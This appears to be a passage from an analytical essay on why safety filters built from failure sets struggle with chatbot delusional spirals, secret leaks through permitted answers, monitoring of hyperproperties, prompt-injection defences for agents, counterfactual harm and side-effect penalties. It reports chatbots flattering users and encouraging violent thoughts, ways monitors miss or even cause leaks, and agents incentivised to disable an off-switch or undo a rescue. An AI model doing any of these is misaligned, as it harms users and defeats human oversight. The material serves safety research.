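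*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. The researchers wrote 28 labels, such as "the user expresses a delusional belief", and had a language model apply them. The model's agreement with human readers was 0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the human readers' agreement with each other was 0.61. A filter could therefore detect such signs in a message about as reliably as people can.

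The signs of harm can appear in conversations that harm no one. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages in these logs showed markers of sycophancy, but the study has no comparison group of unharmed users. Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate that leading models are sycophantic 50% to 70% of the time in ordinary tests. The two measures differ, but they suggest that a count of flattering replies would also climb in many harmless conversations.

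Some of the harms Moore and colleagues found can be identified from a single message. When users disclosed violent thoughts, for example, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. A designer can forbid such encouragement with a factory rule, without keeping a running count across messages.

Milder harms may take a year to show up. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an AI companion service, and followed up about a year later, when only 439 responded. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because people spent less time with other humans. The researchers corrected statistically for the dropouts, but a survey can't establish the cause. By the time a chatbot can be labeled harmful on evidence like this, the company may have replaced it.

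### How wide a range of people to allow for

Even with a perfect list of harms, the theorem's assumption about human behaviour would still be a problem. If designers allow for anything a user might do, they have to include a user who hurts himself whatever the chatbot says, and even if it says nothing. The safe set is then empty, as it was for the car on a busy road.

Narrowing the range makes a filter possible but may make the premise false. Bajcsy and Fisac, for example, suggest leaving out people who act harmfully while aware of the consequences. Chandra and colleagues describe Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, who came to believe within weeks that he was trapped in a false universe. On his chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Torres and Allan Brooks, who thought he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery, both came to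 suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but carried on.

In the simulations, this happened even to users who reasoned perfectly. Knowing that the chatbot might be sycophantic made catastrophe much less likely for them, but still more likely than with an impartial chatbot, unless the sycophancy was so frequent that they could detect it. Even ideal reasoners therefore cannot safely be assumed to discount flattery once warned.

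Bajcsy and Fisac answer that better models of people will narrow the range of predicted reactions without excluding the one that occurs. A language model trained on a vast record of human behaviour can predict how a particular person might react in a particular context, so a filter needn't plan for every conceivable reaction. They call the aim "appropriate pessimism", and they expect the assurances to become stronger as AI improves. They also point out that the filter only needs a set of reactions that contains the real one, which is easier to get right than the probability of each reaction.

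Some evidence supports them. In Fang and colleagues' trial, people's dependence early in the month strongly predicted their dependence at the end, so a system given the early score could rule out many outcomes. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) describes simulated users based on documented suicides, psychoses and other real cases, which let developers look for harmful replies without putting anyone at risk. But these simulations can represent only the kinds of breakdown that have already happened. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) warns that tests with short simulated conversations may miss behaviour that emerges in real conversations, which can run for days.

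Rare users are a harder problem, because a model of people can be right about nearly everyone and still leave out those who are harmed most. Bajcsy and Fisac accept that assurances for such systems will probably remain statistical for the foreseeable future, and that very unlikely but dramatic failures could still occur. Chandra and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that 0.1% of a billion users is still a million people.

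Their reply can at least be tested. Developers could have a model predict the range of each new user's reactions, then count how many users react outside that range. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 do, they would need about 3,000 users in a row with no exception. Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, which is large for this field, had 2,028 participants.

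## An assistant that leaks a secret through permitted answers

A chatbot filter is hard to build partly because nobody can observe a user's beliefs. A leaked secret causes a different problem, which remains even if the state contains every relevant fact.

Suppose an AI assistant manages a woman's calendar, and a colleague asks whether she is free on Tuesday at three. The only thing that could fill that hour is a cancer appointment, which she wants to keep private. The assistant answers "busy" if she has the appointment and "free" if she doesn't. Both answers are true, and neither mentions her health. But a colleague who knows how the assistant works can tell from the answer whether she has the appointment.

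### Why no set of acceptable runs fits

An assistant that always gives one of these two answers can behave in four ways.

| Assistant | Answer with an appointment | Answer without one | Reveals the secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always busy | busy | busy | no |
| Always free | free | free | no |
| Truthful | busy | free | yes |
| Reversed | free | busy | yes |

A run here consists of the secret and the answer, so there are four possible runs. An assistant passes if every run it can produce is in the designer's set of acceptable runs. Suppose the designer wants a set for which both harmless assistants pass and the truthful one fails.

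The always-busy assistant can produce the runs (appointment, busy) and (no appointment, busy), so the set of acceptable runs must contain both. The always-free assistant can produce (appointment, free) and (no appointment, free), so the set must contain those too, which makes all four runs acceptable. The truthful assistant, which leaks the secret, can produce only (appointment, busy) and (no appointment, free), so it also passes. Therefore no set of acceptable runs admits both harmless assistants and rejects the leaking one.

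The proof also covers failure sets, because a failure set defines acceptable runs as those that never enter it. Augmenting the state with a longer record of the calendar and the conversation doesn't help, because that record can still be the same for a harmless assistant and a leaking one. A designer could add the assistant's program to the state and forbid programs that leak, but would then need another way to determine which programs leak.

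The proof rules out an exact failure set, but the designer can still prevent the leak with one that is stricter than necessary. If the failure set contains every answer except "busy", the truthful assistant fails, but so does the harmless assistant that always answers "free".

### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined a requirement that does separate these assistants. Under their definition of noninterference, one group of users does not interfere with another if what the first group does with certain commands has no effect on what the second group sees. To test this, take any history of commands, delete the first group's commands, and compare the second group's view before and after:

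view(history) = view(history without the secret commands)

In the calendar example, the secret command is the one that entered the appointment. Deleting that command changes the truthful assistant's answer from "busy" to "free", so the truthful assistant fails. The answers of the two harmless assistants stay the same.

This test needs a second run for comparison, so nobody can apply it to one run alone. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gave such requirements their name. A hyperproperty is a set of acceptable systems, each represented by all the runs it can produce, whereas an ordinary requirement is a set of acceptable runs. For the four assistants above, noninterference is the set that contains "always busy" and "always free".

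A safety filter removes runs, which can turn a harmless system into one that leaks. Suppose an assistant ignores the calendar and picks its answer by tossing a coin. It can produce all four runs, and its answers reveal nothing about the calendar. A designer then adds a filter to stop it from calling the woman free when she has an appointment. This removes the run (appointment, free), so "free" now proves that she has no appointment. If the chance of an appointment was 10% beforehand, "busy" raises it to about 18%. Removing runs can't violate an ordinary requirement, because if every run was acceptable before, the remaining ones still are. Clarkson and Schneider give a similar example, in which a system outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit at random, and a narrower version outputs only the secret bit.

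For assistants that behave randomly, the requirement has to compare probabilities. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states this requirement for agents that run on language models. If only the secret changes, the probability distribution of everything the agent sends out may differ by at most a small amount, δ. The difference is 0 for the coin-tossing assistant and 1 for the truthful one. It is 0.5 for the coin-tossing assistant with the filter, which always answers "busy" if there is an appointment and does so half the time if there isn't.

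### What a monitor learns from one run

A monitor that sees an appointment in the calendar and the answer "busy" can't distinguish a truthful assistant from one that always answers "busy". The run is the same in both cases, so the monitor has to stop both assistants or neither. Even with all the facts about this run, including the secret, it lacks the answer the assistant would have given without the appointment. Li and colleagues describe the same problem for people who review an agent's tools before use, since confidentiality depends on comparing two runs and the reviewer has evidence about only one. The theorem about exact monitors in the discussion of software agents doesn't help either, because it requires a forbidden sequence of actions that a monitor can detect.

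A monitor can detect some leaks by storing earlier runs and comparing them. *The Complexity of Monitoring Hyperproperties* (Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner, 2021) describes a real leak from a website that manages conference submissions. The site listed two papers as "pending", but the session column read "not yet assigned" for one and was blank for the other. Two papers from another conference, whose results were already out, differed in the same way, with "not yet assigned" for the accepted paper and a blank for the rejected one. Although no single row was wrong, an author who compared all four could work out both pending decisions.

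A monitor with memory also can't prevent every leak. It could make the calendar assistant repeat its first answer every week, so that no two recorded runs conflict. But the first answer would still reveal whether the woman had an appointment in the first week.

Some requirements can't be checked from any number of recorded runs. One such requirement is that every run starting from a secret state must look the same to outsiders as some run starting from a public one. If the recordings don't include a matching run, one may still appear later. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa, 2025) addresses this by having the monitor construct the comparison runs itself. This requires a description of what the system could have done, which a recording doesn't provide.

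### How stopping the assistant can reveal the secret

A monitor usually responds by stopping the system, but stopping it can itself leak information. If a filter blocks the answer only when the woman has an appointment, the colleague learns about the appointment when no answer comes. Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2022), in *Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties*, note that shutting a system down therefore can't ensure privacy. Unlike the braking car's fallback, which only had to avoid the obstacle, a fallback that protects a secret also has to be triggered equally often whatever the secret is.

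One blocked answer reveals at most one yes-or-no fact about the secret. But Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) point out in *The LLMbda Calculus* that the leak can grow if software outside the monitored part automatically retries after each block. Whether each attempt is blocked can reveal another such fact, until the whole secret has leaked.

### Running two copies side by side

Engineers can turn noninterference back into a failure set by changing what counts as a state. They run two copies of the assistant with the same question but different secrets, and treat the states of both copies as one combined state. The failure set contains every combined state in which the colleague has received different answers from the two copies. The truthful assistant enters this set at once, because one copy answers "busy" and the other "free", while the two harmless assistants never enter it.

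Clarkson and Schneider prove more generally that if two runs are always enough to show that a system violates a hyperproperty, and nothing later can undo the violation, then the hyperproperty is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of two copies of the system. The same holds for any fixed number of runs and copies. Engineers can then use invariance as they did for the car, by showing that if the public parts of the two copies match now, they will match after the next step. *Supporting Secured Integration of Microarchitectural Defenses* (2026) applies this construction to processors. It duplicates a model of the processor, lets the secrets differ, and checks that everything an attacker could observe stays the same in both copies.

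This reply to the proof is strong because it keeps the mathematics of failure sets and changes only the state. But the second copy represents a run that didn't happen, so engineers need a model of the system or a way to run it again. The construction is a natural fit for use before release, when engineers can choose both secrets.

Using it as a filter on a live assistant takes more care. Suppose the filter deletes any appointment from a copy of the calendar, runs the assistant on both calendars, and refuses to answer if the results differ. When there is an appointment, the results differ and the colleague gets a refusal. When there is none, the calendars are identical and the colleague hears "free", so a refusal reveals the appointment. The filter therefore has to run the assistant on the calendar both with and without an appointment every time, whichever is real. If the secret has many possible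 values, it has to compare the results for all of them. If the assistant's answers involve randomness, every run also needs the same random numbers, or the answers may differ by chance.

Two copies are not always enough. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that splits a secret into k pieces and may output one piece in each run. It takes k runs to show that the system has given away the whole secret, so no fixed number of copies is enough for a rule that covers every possible k.

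Secure multi-execution prevents the leak, rather than detecting it, by running several copies of the assistant. One copy runs for the woman, with her real calendar, and a second runs for her colleagues, with a dummy value in place of anything secret. Colleagues receive only what the second copy writes. That copy has never received the secret, so its answers can't depend on it, however complicated the assistant is. This holds only if the secret doesn't reach the second copy by another route, such as shared memory or a delay caused by the first copy. The drawback is that colleagues get answers based on the dummy calendar. They always hear "busy" if it is full, and if it is empty they always hear "free" and book meetings during her treatment.

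### Allowing some disclosure

Answering a question about a calendar reveals something about it, so a designer may want to permit only that disclosure. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) compares pairs of an agent's runs with pairs of runs of a reference program, whose disclosures count as acceptable. It also shows how such a comparison can fail. Suppose the reference program accepts one guess at a secret and replies whether the guess is right, while an attacker has made the agent send the whole secret. For any two possible secrets, some guess would get different replies from the reference program. The agent therefore passes a comparison that can use a new guess for each pair, although one reply from the reference program reveals far less than the whole secret. Fixing the guess before comparing any secrets prevents this error.

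### Labelling data and checking it at the exit

A less demanding method labels each piece of data and checks the labels before anything leaves the system. Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, which does this for language-model agents, and describe it in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025).

One kind of label lists the people who may read the data. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text based on both. A second kind marks whether the data comes from a trusted source. FIDES can't determine which parts of the input a language model used, so it gives the model's output the combined labels of all the input. It then checks the labels against the policy before each action.

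Once the labels are part of the state, "sending a message to someone not allowed to read it" is an ordinary failure set that a short program can check without comparing runs. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the rule also rejects a harmless assistant. If an assistant reads the private calendar and then answers "busy" whatever it says, the answer carries the calendar's label and FIDES blocks it. FIDES would also stop the assistant from sending a colleague the lunch menu after reading the calendar.

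To reduce this problem, FIDES gives the main model a placeholder, such as "email 1", instead of the restricted data. The main model can call a separate model, which has no access to tools, to summarise the data, and can then pass on the summary without reading it.

The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo, the benchmark of hidden instructions. All the agents in this table used GPT-4o. The percentages are the share of legitimate tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking.

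| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no label checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary, with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES, with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The zero counts exclude a few cases that AgentDojo counts as successful attacks, including some messages that the policy allows. The label checks stopped every attack that broke the policy, but FIDES completed far fewer tasks than an agent without checks. GPT-4o's mistakes with the placeholders caused part of the drop. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. The policy itself blocks other tasks. For instance, some banking tasks tell the agent to follow instructions in a file, but the policy forbids payments based on untrusted text.

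Later work tries to block less. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), agents completed 33.2% of AgentDojo tasks under the FIDES label policy and 62.5% under a policy based on where each piece of data came from. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs influenced an output and drops the labels of the rest. In its test, a FIDES-like policy still blocked all 34 attacks. But if the estimate misses an influence, the system drops a label it should have kept.

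### What the labels miss

AgentDojo mostly tests whether an attacker can take control of an agent, so the zeros don't show that FIDES would stop every leak like the calendar example. Costa and colleagues guarantee only "explicit secrecy", which covers data that the agent copies or transforms but not what an observer infers from its choice of actions. They considered full noninterference too restrictive because it would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after the agent reads something secret.

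Such inferences are hard to track because a monitor that only follows the running program can't label a change the program doesn't make. Suppose a program sets the reply to "busy", then changes it to "free" if the calendar is empty, and the system labels the reply as secret only when that change happens. If there is an appointment, "busy" goes out without a label. If there is none, the system labels "free" as secret and blocks it. The colleague can then tell whether the calendar is empty by whether a reply arrives. Garby and colleagues found a gap of this kind in CaMeL, another system that tracks labels for agents.

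Their own system has a computer-checked proof that every program written in its language satisfies noninterference, including programs that a language model writes as it goes. The proof doesn't cover what an observer learns from whether a program finishes. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent built this way resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks. Turning those checks on halved CaMeL's score. Full noninterference may therefore limit agents less than Costa and colleagues expected, at least for banking tasks.

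Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, tested leaks more directly, with assistants that hold private records and outsiders who try to extract them. They count it as disclosure if the assistant confirms a fact, denies it or reveals it through selective edits. Their system, FlowSeal, labels each record with its owner and checks every attempt to write or share something. It limited leaks to 0–3.3% of the private items, depending on the test, and completed 72.4% of legitimate tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best rival defence. The labels determine when a check happens, but a separate language model judges whether a message discloses a protected record. That judgement can be wrong, so the test results don't guarantee that leaks will stay this rare.

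### False statements and inferences from public facts

An assistant can satisfy noninterference and still cause harm by what it tells people. The always-free assistant reveals nothing, but it tells colleagues that the woman is free while she is in hospital. An assistant that told anyone who asked about her that she had been dismissed for theft would also pass the test, because deleting her private records wouldn't change its answer.

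Unlike the leak, a false statement can be detected from a single run if the state records what is true, as the filter against delusional spirals also required. A designer can then write "the assistant has stated something false" as a failure set.

Harmful inferences from public facts are harder to specify. Suppose a stranger asks an assistant whether a woman is ill. The assistant has no access to her medical records, but it finds that she has withdrawn from a race, that her sister is raising money for a cancer charity, and that she has cancelled talks every third Tuesday. It concludes that she is probably having chemotherapy. Every input was public, so no label blocks the answer. Deleting her medical records wouldn't change the answer, so noninterference holds.

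Goguen and Meseguer stated in 1982 that their approach did not address how someone could infer unauthorised information from authorised information. A designer can label a combination of facts as secret even if each fact is public, but somebody has to recognise beforehand that a race result, a charity page and three cancelled talks together reveal a diagnosis.

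## A treatment that kills patients who would have lived

To test whether the calendar assistant leaks, we have to compare its answer with the one it would have given had the secret been different. Harm requires the same kind of comparison on the most widely discussed philosophical account, under which an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. If that is right, the outcome alone doesn't determine whether an action did harm, and a failure set built from bad outcomes won't distinguish actions that did harm from actions that didn't.

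### Two treatments with the same death rate

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom survive anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. Under either treatment, 80% of patients survive.

Everyone who dies after treatment 1 would have died without it, but treatment 2 kills some people who would have recovered on their own. Richens and colleagues assume that the allergy is equally common among those who would have recovered and those who wouldn't. On that assumption, half of the allergic patients, or 10% of all patients, die because of the treatment.

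| Out of 100 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would have died untreated, but survive | 30 | 40 |
| Would have died untreated, and die | 20 | 10 |
| Would have lived untreated, and survive | 50 | 40 |
| Would have lived untreated, but die | 0 | 10 |

Suppose a safety filter has the failure set "the patient is dead" and limits the probability of entering it. A limit of 20% allows both treatments, a limit of 15% blocks both, and no limit allows one and blocks the other. A designer can forbid treatment 2 by name, but only after somebody has worked out that it does the harm.

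### Harm compared with a default action

Richens and colleagues measure harm against a default action, which here is no treatment. Leaving out the patient's background for brevity, the harm of action a with outcome y is

h(a, y) = sum over y* of P(y* under the default, given a and y) × max{0, U(default, y*) − U(a, y)}

U is how good an outcome is for the patient, and y* is an outcome she might have had under the default. The maximum means that a case counts only if she would have been better off under the default.

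The probability comes from a structural causal model, a set of equations that determine the outcome from the action and some hidden factors. Here, these are whether the patient would recover unaided, whether she is resistant to treatment 1 and whether she is allergic to treatment 2. The actual outcome gives some information about these factors. The model then keeps them fixed and computes what would have happened under the default action.

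If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, a death after treatment 2 has a harm of 0.5, because half of those who die would have lived without it. A death after treatment 1 has a harm of 0. The average harm over all patients is 0.1 for treatment 2 and 0 for treatment 1.

Benefit uses the same formula with the two utilities swapped, which gives 0.4 for treatment 2 and 0.3 for treatment 1. Richens and colleagues prove that benefit minus harm equals the average gain over the default. Both treatments gain 0.3, so an agent that maximises average survival has no reason to prefer either. If the agent also subtracts a penalty of λ times the harm, it prefers treatment 1 for any λ above zero.

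The same difficulty arises in another of the paper's examples, where an AI assistant manages Alice's investment. The assistant can multiply her stake by up to 20, add a guaranteed $10 to her return, or cancel the investment. An assistant that penalises variance never adds the $10, because its penalty includes the market's own swings, and it cancels the investment if it is cautious enough. An assistant that penalises harm compared with leaving the investment alone never cancels, but it adds the $10 only if λ is about 12 or more. Below that, it multiplies her stake by 20.

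### What outcome statistics can't show

Richens and colleagues call an objective factual if it scores only the circumstances, the action and the outcome. They call an action strictly harmful if some alternative does at least as well on average and causes less harm. Their theorem applies when there are three available actions, one of them the default, and which of any two is better for the user depends on their outcomes. For every factual objective, an agent that maximises it may then take a strictly harmful action after some change in the environment, even if the agent retrains in the new environment.

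Suppose drugs A and B each leave 80% of patients alive. In one hospital, A kills only people who would have died anyway, and B kills only people who would have lived. In another hospital, the effects are reversed. Each drug's survival rate is the same in both places, so a factual objective ranks the drugs the same way in both. If it ranks one drug higher, that drug is the harmful one in one of the hospitals, and if it ranks them equally, the harmful drug can be chosen in either.

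The theorem shows that such environments exist, but not that they are common or that an agent could do better by learning from the same data. With the penalty on harm, the agent picks the right drug only if it already has the correct causal model for its hospital, and it can't work out which model that is from the survival rates.

### Harm compared with a default utility

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) replace the default action with a default utility, a level of well-being that the person could reasonably expect. An action harms her if she ends up below that level and choosing that action over some alternative caused this outcome instead of a better one. A list of failure states can include every state below the default utility, but it leaves out the causal condition.

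To test for causation, Beckers and colleagues change the action and may hold other facts as they actually were. This matters in cases of pre-emption, where a second cause would have produced the same injury. In one of their examples, a military drone bombs a refugee camp that rebels were about to attack, and everyone in it dies. The refugees would have died anyway, so the formula from Richens and colleagues gives a harm of zero if the default is to hold fire. Beckers and colleagues remove the bombing but hold fixed the fact that the rebels killed nobody. The refugees then live, so on this account the drone harmed them.

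Richens and colleagues can reach the same verdict with a second version of their formula, which ignores chosen causal routes. Here it would ignore the route by which the bombing forestalls the rebels. Beckers and colleagues object that the definition doesn't specify which routes to ignore.

Richens and colleagues answer that people ask different questions about harm, and they illustrate this with two stories. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing $2. In the other, Alice shoots Bob dead so that Eve can't torture him to death. Most people would say that Alice harmed Bob in the theft but not in the shooting. Yet both stories have the same equations and the same ranking of outcomes. No formula that uses only the equations and the ranking can return both verdicts, so someone also has to specify which question about harm is being asked.

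The two definitions still disagree about a drowning soldier. If his officer swims out to rescue him, an enemy sharpshooter will kill the soldier. If the officer stays on the bank, a second sharpshooter will. The officer stays, and the soldier dies. According to Richens and colleagues, under the test that holds facts fixed, the officer harmed the soldier, because the soldier would have lived if the officer had swum out and the first sharpshooter had still not fired. Their own formula gives zero harm, since the soldier dies either way. Zero seems the better answer here, but the same reasoning gives the worse answer for the drone.

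How an injury is classed can depend on which alternatives are considered, as a case with a self-driving car shows. The car will hit a stationary vehicle in eight seconds, and its designers assume that the driver, Bob, needs ten to take over. It steers into the safety fence and injures him, though less badly than the collision would have. Beckers and colleagues class this as harm but not "strict harm", because doing nothing would have been worse. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and that he would have avoided both the vehicle and the fence. If the model includes an alert as an option, and he is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him.

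Counting every alternative also removes the difference between the two treatments. With the figures above, 16% of patients die on treatment 1 but would have lived on treatment 2, and the reverse is true for another 16%. Richens and colleagues object that treatment 1 then counts as harmful, although no patient is worse off for having taken it.

### Failing to help

A default also has to distinguish harming someone from not helping them. Suppose Batman considers giving Robin golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but few people would say that Batman harmed him. Both groups of researchers get this right by choosing a suitable default, "no gift" for one and "no clubs" for the other. Beckers and colleagues point out that the default can change with custom. A waiter who gets no tip has a better claim to have been harmed in the United States than in much of Europe.

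The choice of default also determines the harm when a patient dies untreated. If a doctor should have given treatment 1 and did nothing, the default is treatment 1. Of the patients who die untreated, 60% would have lived with it, so the harm is 0.6. If a passer-by with no duty of care did nothing, the default is no treatment and the harm is zero. The patient, the death and the causal model are the same in both cases, so a failure set that includes the doctor's omission but not the passer-by's needs a variable for the duty of care.

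The definitions give different results when a gift would have prevented a crime. Alice keeps her golf clubs instead of giving one to Bob, and Eve robs him. Eve would have left him alone if he had been holding a club. A definition based on default utility counts the robbery as harm only if the default is higher than Bob's utility after the robbery. But then Alice harmed Bob too, because giving him a club would have prevented the robbery. Richens and colleagues use "no gift" as the default action and attribute the harm to Eve alone.

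Measuring harm against a default action can also miss real harm. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug that sets off a rare and severe allergic reaction. If the guideline treatment is the default, the doctor's action is compared with itself and the harm is zero. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison, not a standard of good conduct, and that the natural default here is no treatment. With that default the drug counts as harmful, but the default has been chosen to produce that verdict.

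### Objections to defining harm

The philosopher Ben Bradley, whom Beckers and colleagues quote, concluded that harm is "a Frankensteinian jumble" and that better-behaved notions should replace it. Two of his main complaints were pre-emption and failing to help. Beckers and colleagues answer that causal models solve pre-emption, and that arguments over the right default reflect real disagreements, such as whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending her life. That is a reasonable defence of the concept, but somebody has to settle the disagreement before a safety filter can run.

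Harm can also be defined without the comparison. On Elizabeth Harman's account, which Richens and colleagues discuss, causing someone pain, disease, disability or death is a harm. This suits a failure set much better, because each item describes a condition a person can be in. Richens and colleagues object that the account misses losses that leave a person well off. If a thief takes half of a lottery jackpot, the thief has harmed the winner even though she is still rich.

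A later reply with nearly the same title, *Counterfactual Harm* (2025), argues that ranking several treatments by counterfactual harm can lead in a circle. Suppose three patients would score 3, 1 and 2 on drug A, 2, 3 and 1 on drug B, and 1, 2 and 3 on drug C. Switching from A to B leaves two of the three worse off, as does switching from B to C or from C back to A. Comparing every drug with the same fixed default avoids the circle because each drug then gets one number, but the ranking depends on which default is used.

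The reply proposes "interventionist harm", which uses only averages that a trial can estimate and so avoids claims about outcomes that nobody can observe. But it can't make the distinction Richens and colleagues wanted between their two treatments, because both raise average survival from 50% to 80%.

### Penalties for side effects

Engineers ran into the same problem when they tried to stop agents from doing needless damage. Weld and Etzioni's agent protected only conditions that a user had written down. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted to avoid such a list. They compare the world with a baseline, a state that stands for how things would otherwise have been, and subtract a penalty from the agent's reward:

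score = reward − β × d(current state; baseline state)

The paper uses a penalty rather than a ban because some jobs require irreversible changes. An agent has to break eggs to make an omelette, but it can cross a room without breaking a vase. The penalty's weight, β, can be set so that the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the time saved by knocking over the vase doesn't outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

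Their measure of damage, relative reachability, is the average loss of access to other states:

d = (1/N) × sum over states s of max{0, R(baseline; s) − R(current; s)}

N is the number of states. R(x; s) measures how easily the agent can get from x to s. It is 1 if the agent is already at s and 0 if the agent can never reach s. In the simplest version, R is also 1 for any state the agent can be sure of reaching, however long that takes.

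Suppose a room contains two vases, so there are four states: both intact, only the left intact, only the right intact, and neither intact. With both intact, the agent can reach all four states. If it breaks one vase, it can reach only two, so the penalty is 0.5. If it breaks both, it can reach only one, so the penalty is 0.75. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, gives a penalty of 1 in both cases. It doesn't account for the amount of damage, just as a failure set of "contact with a person" didn't account for the severity of a collision.

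Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure damage by what the agent could still achieve. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra goals and checks how each action changes its ability to pursue them:

penalty = sum over goals i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

score = R(s, a) − λ × penalty / scale

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could still achieve on goal i if it took action a in state s. The scale keeps the penalty comparable across situations. The goals need not relate to harm. Turner and colleagues generated them at random in small grid worlds, and five were enough, presumably because actions such as wedging a crate in a corner hinder many goals at once.

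The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that disables its own off-switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from disabling the switch.

### How a baseline creates bad incentives

Both methods need a baseline, and each obvious choice rewards some strange behaviour.

| Baseline | Behaviour it can encourage |
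|---|---|
| The world when the agent started | Taking sushi off a conveyor belt before a customer eats it |
| The world if the agent had never acted | Rescuing a vase from a belt, then putting it back to break |
| The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Spilling coffee in a car that would crash if the agent did nothing |

The customer will eat the sushi if the agent does nothing, but the agent still receives a penalty when the world no longer matches its starting state. It therefore has a reason to stop the customer from eating. Comparing the outcome with a world in which the agent never acted removes this reason, because the customer eats the sushi there too.

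That baseline fails with the vase. The vase is on a conveyor belt and will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. Because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, the rescued vase counts as a difference from the baseline at every later step. With a penalty of 1 point a step for 15 steps, the agent ends with 35 points if it leaves the vase safe, but about 48 if it puts the vase back and the vase breaks two steps later. In Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, agents with this baseline did put the vase back under most versions of the penalty.

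Comparing the outcome with a world in which the agent skipped only its latest action solves this problem. The agent incurs the penalty for the rescue once, when it collects the reward, and gains nothing by undoing the rescue. It left the vase safe under every penalty that Krakovna and colleagues tested with this baseline.

But a comparison over a single step misses delayed effects. In one of Turner and colleagues' tests, the agent has two steps in which to disable its off-switch. If it does nothing now, it can still disable the switch at the next step, so disabling it now appears to gain only one step of running time. With a single goal of staying switched on and their usual settings, the penalty is 1 instead of 250. Their simplest agent failed this test. The remedy is to predict what would happen over many steps if the agent then did nothing, which requires a model of the environment.

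The coffee is a case of pre-emption, like the drone. On a winding road, letting go of the wheel leads to a crash that would spill the coffee anyway, so the agent is not penalized for spilling it first. Krakovna and colleagues suggest "keep following the road" as a better baseline, but admit that such defaults are hard to define for every task. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) mentions another proposal, an agent that always hands the decision to a human. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt Turner and colleagues' penalty to language-model agents and let the designer pick the baseline, such as deferring or doing nothing. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, trace the open problems of such penalties to basic design decisions.

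### Adding the comparison to the state

A defender of failure sets can reply that the state should include the comparison. As with the two copies of the calendar assistant, the designer runs a second world alongside the real one. In the second world, the agent took the default action. The system fails if the person is worse off in the real world than in the second.

The reply works if a causal model supplies the second world. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a fully specified structural causal model determines the answer to any such question. In a simulator, designers can rerun events with the same random numbers and a different action. Krakovna and colleagues computed their baselines with a perfect model of the grid world. A doctor can't rerun events to see what would have happened to the same patient without treatment.

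Sometimes a measurement makes it unnecessary to consider the second world. If doctors could test for the allergy, "an allergic patient receives treatment 2" would be an ordinary failure set. A filter that blocked this would prevent every death from treatment 2 without anyone having to work out who would have lived.

Without a test, the filter must use trial data, which give only a range for the harm. The share of patients who would have lived but whom treatment 2 kills can't exceed the 20% who die on it or the 50% who would have lived. It could be zero, if all the allergic patients would have died anyway. The 10% figure is right only if the allergy and natural recovery are unrelated.

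Richens and colleagues suggest using the upper limit when the causal model is unknown, which is the usual cautious approach. But for treatment 1 the limit is also 20%, because survival rates alone can't show that the people who die on it would have died anyway. A filter that allows at most 5% harm would pass treatment 1 and block treatment 2 if it had the full model, but with trial data alone it has to block both.

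Engineers can test whether the braking car's model is wrong by braking on a wet road, but no trial can reveal a mistake in the assumption about the allergy, because models with 0%, 10% and 20% harm all predict the same survival rates. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) presents models whose counterfactual assumptions a user can change without changing any observational or experimental prediction. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026), which works through a similar drug example, calls judging the quality of such a model highly problematic.

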